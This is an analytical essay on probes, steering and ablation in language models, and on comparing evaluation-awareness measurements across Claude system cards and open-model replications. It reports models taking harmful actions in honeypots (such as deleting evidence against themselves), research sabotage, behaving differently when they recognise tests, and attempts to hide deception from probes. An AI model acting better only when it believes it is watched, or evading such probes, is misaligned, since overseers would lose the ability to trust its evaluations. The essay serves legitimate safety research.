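A model can carry information that has little effect on its answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) trained probes on six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. An AUROC calculated from the model's own answer scores rose much more slowly, from 0.524 to 0.909 in Pythia 12B. Better decodability can't explain that rise, because decodability was already near its maximum.

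A probe can succeed where the model fails even if the model didn't lose the information on the way to its output. The earlier example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, in which a model always gives its first word the higher score, shows this. In their notation, the correct class $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the last layer's activation $R$ equals $Z$, and the model's scores for the two classes are $S = (0,\ Z-2)$.

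| Correct class $Z$ | Activation $R$ | Scores $S$ | Model's answer | Probe of $R$ | Decoder of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is right on every error, but so is the decoder of the scores. In general,

$$H(Z\mid R)\le H(Z\mid S)\le H(Z\mid \hat Z),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $Z$ and $\hat Z$ is the model's answer. In the example, these uncertainties are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so the information disappears only when the model picks the higher score. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make every answer right. A new generation could therefore go from 50% to 100% correct with no change in its representation.

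In the binding test, decoders of $R$ and $S$ did about equally well on the final Pythia 1.4B model's wrong answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha's main measure of error was the negative logarithm of the probability a decoder gave to the right word. On this measure, the decoder of the scores had an error 0.007 lower than the other decoder's, with an interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

At step 1,000, the decoder of the scores had an error 1.8 lower than the decoder of the activations, which shows how unreliable this comparison can be. The model calculates the scores from the activations, so the scores can't contain more information, and the difference must come from how well the two decoders learnt. The decoder of the activations had many more coordinates to fit with only 20 examples per word, and it probably made confident mistakes. The same weakness could hide a loss of information in the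 final model.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers can test use more directly by changing the representation and watching the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations. One form of ablation removes a direction by setting the score along it to zero:

$$a_\ell \to a_\ell-(a_\ell\cdot\hat v_\ell)\,\hat v_\ell .$$

In the earlier two-number example, the prompt with activations (4, 3) scored 4.8 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation turns its activations into (1.12, −0.84), which score 0. Ordinary prompts scored 2.8 on average, so the model may never naturally produce a score of 0. Setting the score to 2.8 would be a gentler test. If ablation changes the output, the model was relying on that direction. Steering shows that adding more of the direction can change the output, which may be true even if the direction plays no part in the model's usual answers.

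Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, so both tests need a control change of the same size. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes steering Gemma 3 27B with a probe that predicts which of two tasks the model would choose. The steering vector was 3% as long as a typical activation, and the experiment used only pairs of tasks between which the model did not choose consistently. Steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random vectors of the same length shifted it by −0.8% on average. When the steering vector was longer than 5% of a typical activation, the model's replies became incoherent.

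A random vector is a weak control because it is unlikely to match anything the model uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), steering a Llama model towards a task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had a larger effect than a random vector (0.54 against 0.18), but three unrelated, non-random vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The effect in Qwen was therefore not specific to the intended vector.

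Ablation needs similar care. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a truth probe on the model. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which does for one model what a crosscoder does for two. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

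When Tiwari and colleagues removed features from both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Most of the changed answers went from "true" to "false" (86 of 90 in one test), so the model had not become more honest. A probe's score can evidently depend largely on features that have little effect on the answer, so a probe could get a higher AUROC on a newer model because of such features alone.

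The size of the contrast is less certain. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. The random features were also a weak control, because they matched the others in number but not in how much they changed the activations. Removing them barely changed the model's predictions, as one would expect if most were inactive.

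Steering strength also needs a common scale. Adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 10 drastically but one of length 100 only slightly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that activations get longer as models get larger. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the length of each added vector to a fixed fraction of the length of the activation it changes.

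In Xun's main result, adding the probe's direction to Pythia's activations had no more effect than adding a random vector in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects were harmful. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce about two effects beyond Xun's threshold. Xun concludes that models represent information long before it influences their answers. But the main measure uses a vector of length 1, while the activations' typical size along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, so the added vector became relatively smaller. Xun replies that the effects stayed flat across all the strengths tested, but this doesn't show what a much larger vector would do. Ravulapalli and Chadha, also using Pythia, found large effects with vectors half as long as the activation itself, though on a different task.

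### What the repair counts show

Ravulapalli and Chadha used steering to correct wrong answers in the binding test. Their vector points from the model's answer towards a target word, which is the right answer in one condition and the probe's answer in another. The last column of the table shows the result of adding a random vector of the same length to the activations of Pythia 1.4B.

| Step | Wrong answers | Repaired with the true target | Repaired with the probe's target | Repaired with a random vector |
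|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |

The success rate of repairs using the probe's target rose from 19% at step 8,000 to 64% at the end of training. This rise doesn't show that the representation gained influence over the answer. Steering towards the true target already worked 80% of the time at step 8,000, so the early rate was low mostly because the probe often identified the wrong word.

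When the probe chooses the right word, the two interventions are identical, so their results can differ only where the probe is wrong. At step 8,000, the true target repaired 183 more answers than the probe's target did. The probe must therefore have chosen the wrong word in at least 183 of the 298 cases. At the end of training, it must have done so in at least 67 of 271.

A rough calculation can separate the probe's improvement from the model's response if we assume that a wrong target never repairs an answer, and that the true target works equally often whether or not the probe would have chosen it. The probe was then right in about 56/0.80 = 70 of the wrong answers at step 8,000, or 23%, and in about 174/0.89 = 196 at the end, or 72%. Its accuracy about tripled, while the true target's success rate rose by only about a tenth, from 80% to 89%. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't make this calculation,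 and they point out that their saved totals can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would take a record of the probe's target and the outcome for every prompt.

The damage to correct answers supports the same reading. At step 8,000, steering with the probe's target reduced the number of correct answers on the 400 prompts from 102 (25.5%) to 95 (23.8%). If this is the run behind the table, as the matching number of failures suggests, steering repaired 56 answers and spoiled about 63, so counting only the repairs would have made it look helpful. By design, the method changes nothing when the probe agrees with the model, so every spoiled answer was one where the model was right and the probe was wrong. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and spoiled only a handful of the 129 answers that were already right.

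Even the true target doesn't cleanly test the model's response, because Ravulapalli and Chadha build the vector from the probe's weights in both conditions. A poor probe may be why almost nothing worked at step 1,000. They also used different layers at different checkpoints. The pattern is different in Pythia 6.9B, where repairs with the true target rose from 46% to 87% between step 8,000 and the end of training, and repairs with the probe's target rose from 16% to 55%. Since repairs with the true target nearly doubled, the probe's better choice of words can't account for all of the increase with the probe's target.

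### Steering two generations

Steering results are even harder to compare between generations, because the best layer can differ. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model and layer 13 in an OLMo model. *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of binding by the same team, fixed the intervention layer in advance. Steering with the probe's target repaired 25% to 59% of failures in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four models from other families. In those four, even the true target repaired only 13% to 38%, so the choice of layer, as well as the probe, limited the result. If one of them had been a successor to Pythia, it might have seemed to use the representation less.

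Models can also respond differently to steering along the same direction. Heidari and colleagues steered Olmo 3 at four stages of training and measured how much more often its replies showed awareness of being tested. From SFT onwards, the probe's direction barely moved (cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages), but the response to steering still changed. In the 7B model, it became stronger with further training. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base model, fell after SFT and partly recovered in the final reasoning model. Later layers may have come to use the same direction differently, which corresponds to a change in $b$ in the invented example.

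The response was also much smaller in the 32B model than in the 7B one, but Heidari and colleagues tested only layers 22 to 40 of the larger model, and a better layer may lie outside that range. With Qwen3 32B, some combinations of layer and strength produced empty replies, which the researchers left out of the averages. Leaving out such failures makes the comparison misleading if a newer model breaks down at a lower strength than its predecessor.

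Side effects can make steering look more specific than it is. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B towards "easy" along their difficulty direction, it solved more problems, but its replies also became shorter and contained more code. On one problem, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote a program and got the answer. Part of the improvement may come from preventing repetition. In a newer model that rarely repeats itself, the same steering might not help, even if the model represented difficulty in the same way.

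For the invented case, the researcher should choose each model's layer using separate prompts, then measure the effect at a range of strengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer, which would help here. A more natural unit is the distance between the average scores of test prompts and ordinary ones, which was 5 in the two-number example. One unit then shifts a typical ordinary prompt's score to that of a typical test prompt in the same model.

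She could then shrink that distance in the newer model until the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.70, the older model's level. A probe refitted on the altered activations should also score about 0.70. If it still scored 0.85, the model would have the same information along other directions, and an unchanged refusal rate would be little evidence that the information doesn't affect refusals. If refusals in tests fell from 60% to 40%, she would need to check that refusals of ordinary users' requests hadn't fallen as well. She would also need to check that an equally large change in other directions didn't cause a similar drop in test refusals.

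### Training models that differ in one factor

Steering can't show why the representation differs between generations. To find out, researchers can train models that differ in only one respect and measure the representation and behaviour in each.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) compares small models that solve Rubik's Cubes. One group learnt only to predict the next move of a solution. Another learnt from the same solutions but also had to predict the colours on the cube after each move. Both groups were then trained with the same reinforcement learning. With five seeds in each group, the models without colour training solved 16.9% of the standard cubes, and those with it solved 29.6%. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.4 points in both groups, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

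Colour training also made the cube's state easier for probes to read. Gupta and colleagues then used the probes to overwrite the represented cube with a different one. Models with colour training more often chose a good move for the substitute cube, which suggests they relied more on the representation.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the later training fixed and varied only how much colour training came before it. Across 41 models, the correlation between probe accuracy and improvement from RL was 0.80 for the simpler 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the standard 3×3×3 cube. Leaving out the seven or so models with the lowest probe accuracy raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. They argue that those models were too weak for their gains to mean much, but the strength of the correlation for the standard cube depends heavily on whether those models are excluded.

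Even this experiment doesn't rule out a common cause, because it controls the training and not the representation. Predicting colours might also improve other parts of the network that help to choose moves. The overwriting test makes a direct link more plausible, but it doesn't measure how much of the 12.7-point difference depends on the representation. Gupta and colleagues could estimate that by weakening the representation in the better models to the level of the others, then testing the weakened models on the cubes again.

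Their models have 8 or 16 layers and only solve cubes. Doing the same with a language model takes far more computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, training Pythia 1.4B once takes 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. An A100, a common AI processor, would need about 5,600 hours for this at 40% of its top speed. Training two versions with five seeds each would take about 56,000 hours. Xun's whole study, which trained only probes, took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100s. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 15,000 times as much computation as training Pythia 1.4B once, so nobody is likely to train ten versions of it to answer a question about one probe.

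Starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than retraining from the beginning. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to edit the text between two checkpoints, repeat that part of the training, and compare the result with the original model. The pronoun experiment on Pythia used a similar approach. Repeating the last 7% of Pythia 1.4B's training would take about 400 hours on one A100. However, a late edit can't show what the same text would have done earlier in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running several experiments within one training run, after checking that they don't affect each other.

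The researcher could train four versions of one OLMo checkpoint. Two would get extra documents about AI tests, and the other two would get the same amount of other text. One version from each pair would then get safety training. If the documents raised the AUROC with or without safety training, but raised refusals in tests only with it, neither the documents nor the safety training alone would explain the behaviour. She would then weaken the representation in the version that had both. If its refusals in tests fell to the level of the version with safety training but no extra test documents, while its refusals of ordinary requests stayed the same, she would have good evidence that the documents raised refusals by changing the representation.

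## What can be learnt about closed models?

The researcher could retrain an OLMo checkpoint, or weaken one of its representations, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights private. Outsiders can send these models prompts and read the replies, but they can't record activations, train probes on them or use them to steer the models. They can therefore test only one of the four claims, the one about behaviour.

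Outsiders also know less about what changed between releases. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.6, both models were trained on public web data up to May 2025. As with Llama 3.1 and 3.3, the shared cutoff doesn't show whether the two models share a base, and nobody outside Anthropic can compare the weights. Anthropic does disclose that it started Opus 4.6's training in written reasoning with examples from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, so the newer model may have inherited some of Opus 4.5's habits.

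Even the behaviour isn't fully visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains that when the model reasons at great length, a smaller model summarises the later part before users see it. This is rare, and software developers can ask for the full text, but someone counting how often the model mentions being tested could miss some cases. Comparisons also can't be repeated once a developer has retired the older model. Both sides in the dispute over GPT-4's drift could still query the two versions in question.

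A developer can measure both representations and behaviour, including in snapshots (checkpoints) that it never releases. Outsiders see only the measurements it publishes. Since September 2025, Anthropic has published a series of such measurements of evaluation awareness.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot, checked that it worked on others, and ranked its features by how much their average activation had grown. One set of prompts was made up of honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. The feature whose activation grew most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have activated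 the feature.

The labels are uncertain. The ten features that grew most on honeypots also include one for JavaScript code and one for colons in data files, and Anthropic chose which features to study further. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked to recognise tests, was not especially good at it compared with earlier models. Anthropic suggests that the ability may have existed since early in post-training, and that later training made it more prominent.

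Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 directions linked to evaluation awareness. Ten were features, and four were differences between contrasting prompts. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, not suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
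| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 stated in over 80% of the honeypots that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such statements less common. Suppressing ten random features as a control had a smaller effect on the statements and led to no harmful actions. If Anthropic tried each control on all 100 prompts, there were 0 harmful actions in 1,000 trials, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 8 or 9 in 100. The evidence from research sabotage is weaker. If two harmful actions fell at random among 50 trials with suppression and 50 without, both would fall in the same group about half the time.

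Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but not all of it. On honeypots, suppressing the most effective direction in Sonnet 4.5 removed up to 9 points of the 11-percentage-point difference between the models. On research sabotage, suppression removed only about a tenth of the difference. Both comparisons used Sonnet 4 without suppression. If suppression also raised Sonnet 4's honeypot rate, from 11% to 20%, the models would differ by 11 points with or without suppression, and awareness would explain none of the improvement. If Sonnet 4 stayed at 11%, the difference would shrink to 2 points, and awareness would explain most of the improvement. Anthropic expects other Claude models to have some of the same sensitivity, so measuring Sonnet 4 with suppression could change the conclusion.

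Anthropic suppressed awareness of being tested in two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5. The earlier snapshot's behaviour changed more, and on honeypots its rate of misaligned behaviour sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's. This supports Anthropic's view that later training also improved behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

To see how much these directions normally affect behaviour, Anthropic sampled 1,000 replies from the unsteered earlier snapshot. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of the features separated harmful from harmless replies better than chance, but only weakly. Most of the variation between replies must have other causes.

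Anthropic also compared the two generations' outputs directly, by exaggerating the difference between their logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{4.5} + \alpha\,(z_{4.5}-z_{4}) .$$

If Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, the amplified model with $\alpha=1$ gives it 3. On honeypots, the amplified model stated more often that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its reply. This method doesn't need activations, but it needs both models' scores for every possible next token, so an outsider who receives only text can't use it.

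### How the measurements changed

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, including prompts that resembled honeypots. The finished model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, describes the fourth round of suppression experiments. In the table, a "contrast" is a direction calculated from opposing prompts.

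| Model | Version | What Anthropic suppressed | Controls | Effect on harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Final and earlier snapshots | Ten features, four contrasts | Random features | Increases on some tests |
| Opus 4.5 | Final | Several features, four contrasts (two of them new) | Random features | Slight increases in a few settings |
| Opus 4.6 | Final | The same four contrasts | Neutral contrasts | Moderate increase in audits with one contrast, little elsewhere |
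| Mythos Preview | An early version | Three new contrasts | Neutral contrasts | Moderate increases in audits with all three |

The audits in the last column are long test conversations in which one AI model sets up a situation for the model under test and an AI grader scores what happens.

Anthropic judged the effect on behaviour "noticeably weaker" in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5 and inferred that evaluation awareness was less prominent in the newer model, though it warned that the two sets of experiments were not directly comparable. The honeypots that had produced the clearest effect in Sonnet 4.5 were not among the tests for Opus 4.5. Suppression also had no effect on research sabotage in Opus 4.5, but its effect in Sonnet 4.5 had been only one or a few cases in 50. In the audits of Opus 4.5, suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the change in behaviour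 probably came from disturbing the model.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are the easiest to compare, because Anthropic used the same four contrasts and list of tests for both. But it steered Opus 4.5 only at the middle layer, and Opus 4.6 at all layers with a lower strength. In Opus 4.6, one of the contrasts had a much larger effect than the controls. That could mean the newer model relies more on this direction, or that steering at every layer is more effective. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the layers and the strength but replaced all the contrasts and slightly changed the audit scenarios. So between each pair of consecutive cards, Anthropic changed either the directions or how it applied them.

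One of the new contrasts for Mythos Preview is between an agent that behaves differently when observed and one that doesn't. Anthropic had argued that its contrasts for Sonnet 4.5 probably encoded awareness without also encoding ethics, because the prompts never mentioned good or bad behaviour. That argument is harder to make for a prompt about an agent that changes its behaviour when nobody is watching.

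Suppression mostly made both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations for Opus 4.6. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in ordinary use than in the tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would do this in ordinary use too.

Anthropic also tried to detect unstated awareness of being tested. For Opus 4.6, it used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each reply to a blackmail scenario. A reply counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested a test. The rates were very high, but this rule makes high rates easy to reach. If the tool wrongly suggested a test for 2% of tokens, independently, 64% of replies would count as showing awareness even if none did.

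For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied a similar tool to the point just before each of the model's turns in the audits. The tool found signs of awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of turns, and unstated awareness in 28.7% of conversations. It flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns in which Anthropic's staff used the model for programming. These figures do not show that awareness fell between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because the scenarios, the tool and the unit of counting all differ. Anthropic also built a difference-of-means probe for Mythos Preview, and its scores correlated only weakly with the tool's judgements. If two measures of awareness correlate so weakly within one model, switching measures between generations could easily produce a false trend.

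Anthropic has since published cards for several more models. The Opus 4.7 card came out on 16 April 2026, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but discussed its alignment risk by reference to Fable 5, a more capable model. The comparison model can therefore change within a single card.

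### Objections to the experiments

An outside researcher who had run similar steering experiments wanted Anthropic to suppress stated awareness in Opus 4.5 further, perhaps to zero, by steering at several layers at once. That would have made the researcher more confident that unstated awareness was gone too. Another researcher objected that steering might eliminate stated awareness by changing something else, such as the model's willingness to say controversial things, while unstated awareness continued to affect its behaviour. The first replied that the two kinds probably rise and fall together, especially if the steering direction comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of a model mentioning tests.

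The results for Opus 4.6 support parts of both positions. Steering at all layers nearly eliminated stated awareness of being tested in the blackmail scenario. Unstated awareness, as measured by the oracle, also fell substantially but remained fairly common. A model that has stopped mentioning tests may therefore still recognise them.

The first researcher also objected to training a model on artificial honeypots and then testing it on similar ones, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic instead trained Opus 4.5 on ordinary conversations in which a user has a convenient but unethical option. The researcher guessed that this made the model depend less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. That would explain why suppression had less effect on Opus 4.5, but the changes to the tests would also explain it.

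A commenter on the Sonnet 4.5 experiments proposed better contrasts, pairing each real user request with a close artificial copy so that the two would differ in little except whether the request was real. The researcher liked the idea but doubted that the open models of the time could tell such pairs apart. Developers are better placed to try it because they have real requests and stronger models.

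*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises similar concerns about a later card. It argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It also notes that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper claims that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

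The evaluators also change from one generation to the next. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 to score its main audits of Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Opus 4.5 to score those of Opus 4.6. If the newer evaluator is stricter, a model that behaves exactly like its predecessor will seem worse. Anthropic avoids much of this problem within a system card by running older models through the current audit, but readers can't compare scores from different cards.

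### Thinking about a word on request

Open models allow outsiders to test at least some findings about closed ones. In 2025, Lindsey studied whether several Claude models could change their internal representation of a word when asked. Lindsey told each model to copy an unrelated sentence while either "thinking about" a given word or not thinking about it, then measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that word's direction. The representation was stronger when the model had been told to think about the word.

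The gap between the two instructions was larger in earlier, less capable Claude models. In the more recent ones, the word's representation faded to its usual level by the last layer, but in others it stayed above that level. Lindsey suggested that more capable models might be more certain of the next word in the sentence, which could displace the other word.

Another team repeated the experiment in 2026 on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion weights, and found the effect in all of them. To find a word's direction, they took each model's activations when asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for all the other words. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the model's activations as it copied the sentence.

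The gap did not clearly grow or shrink with model size. To put the models on a common scale, the team divided each word's gap by its standard deviation across 50 sentences. They also searched for the largest gap at the same 19 relative depths in every model. With only a few models in each family, the comparison could have missed a modest trend.

This doesn't contradict Lindsey's finding that the gap was smaller in more capable Claude models, because the replication compared model sizes within a release and stages of post-training, but not successive generations. The Claude trend could come from post-training. In Tulu 3, preference training reduced the gap at both sizes the team tested, although that is a single model family.

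The fading of the word's representation is a closer match. It was clearest in Qwen3's two largest models, with 32 and 235 billion weights, and absent from all the Tulu 3 checkpoints. The team also tested Lindsey's explanation that growing certainty about the next word causes the word's representation to fade. If this is right, representations should fade at an earlier layer for words where the model becomes certain earlier. The model usually became certain before the representation faded, but earlier certainty was not clearly linked to earlier fading. The explanation therefore has little support in these models, though it could still be right for Claude.

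Lindsey's result raises the question of whether a model that can change its representations on request could also hide deception from a probe. The team tested this on two open models, Qwen3 14B and 32B. They told the models to answer dangerous questions wrongly on purpose, and in some runs also to suppress any sign of deception in their activations. The models still gave wrong answers, but the instructions to suppress signs of deception did not lower a deception probe's score beyond chance variation.

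An open replication can therefore show whether an effect is limited to one developer's models, whether the method works for other researchers, and whether a proposed explanation holds in models that anyone can test. The effect appeared even in models with fewer than a billion weights, so the team suspects that it comes from a simple attention mechanism rather than a form of self-awareness, though they haven't identified the mechanism. The replication can't show whether the differences between Claude generations are real. Only someone with access to the Claude models could find out, for instance, whether Lindsey's trend came from differences in the scale of the activations.

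### What developers could publish

The most useful addition to Anthropic's series would be a set of experiments repeated unchanged on every release. Each system card would report harmful-action rates for the old and new models on the same prompts, with and without suppression. These rates would have supplied the measurement missing from the comparison of Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Anthropic could also have run the same honeypots on Opus 4.5 as on Sonnet 4.5, along with any new tests.

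Developers should still improve their methods, but when they adopt a new one, they can run both it and the old one on at least one model. If Anthropic had also suppressed the four older contrasts in Mythos Preview, readers could have judged whether the new contrasts or the new model explained the result. This requires keeping the weights of older models after retiring them from public use.

The cards could also give more detail behind the charts. Readers need the number of trials for each condition, the exact model snapshot, the grader, and the number of replies left out because steering made them incoherent. For internal comparisons, developers could report the effect at several steering strengths, on a scale comparable between models.

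Developers may have good reason to keep some test prompts private, since published prompts could end up in the training data of later models. They could give the private prompts to an outside evaluator, who would run them on both generations and publish the totals. They could also release the code, a sample of prompts, and results for an open model such as Olmo 3. Outsiders could then try to reproduce the results on the open model and test other controls, layers and contrasts. If the effect disappeared under a reasonable alternative, they could ask the developer to run that alternative on its closed models.
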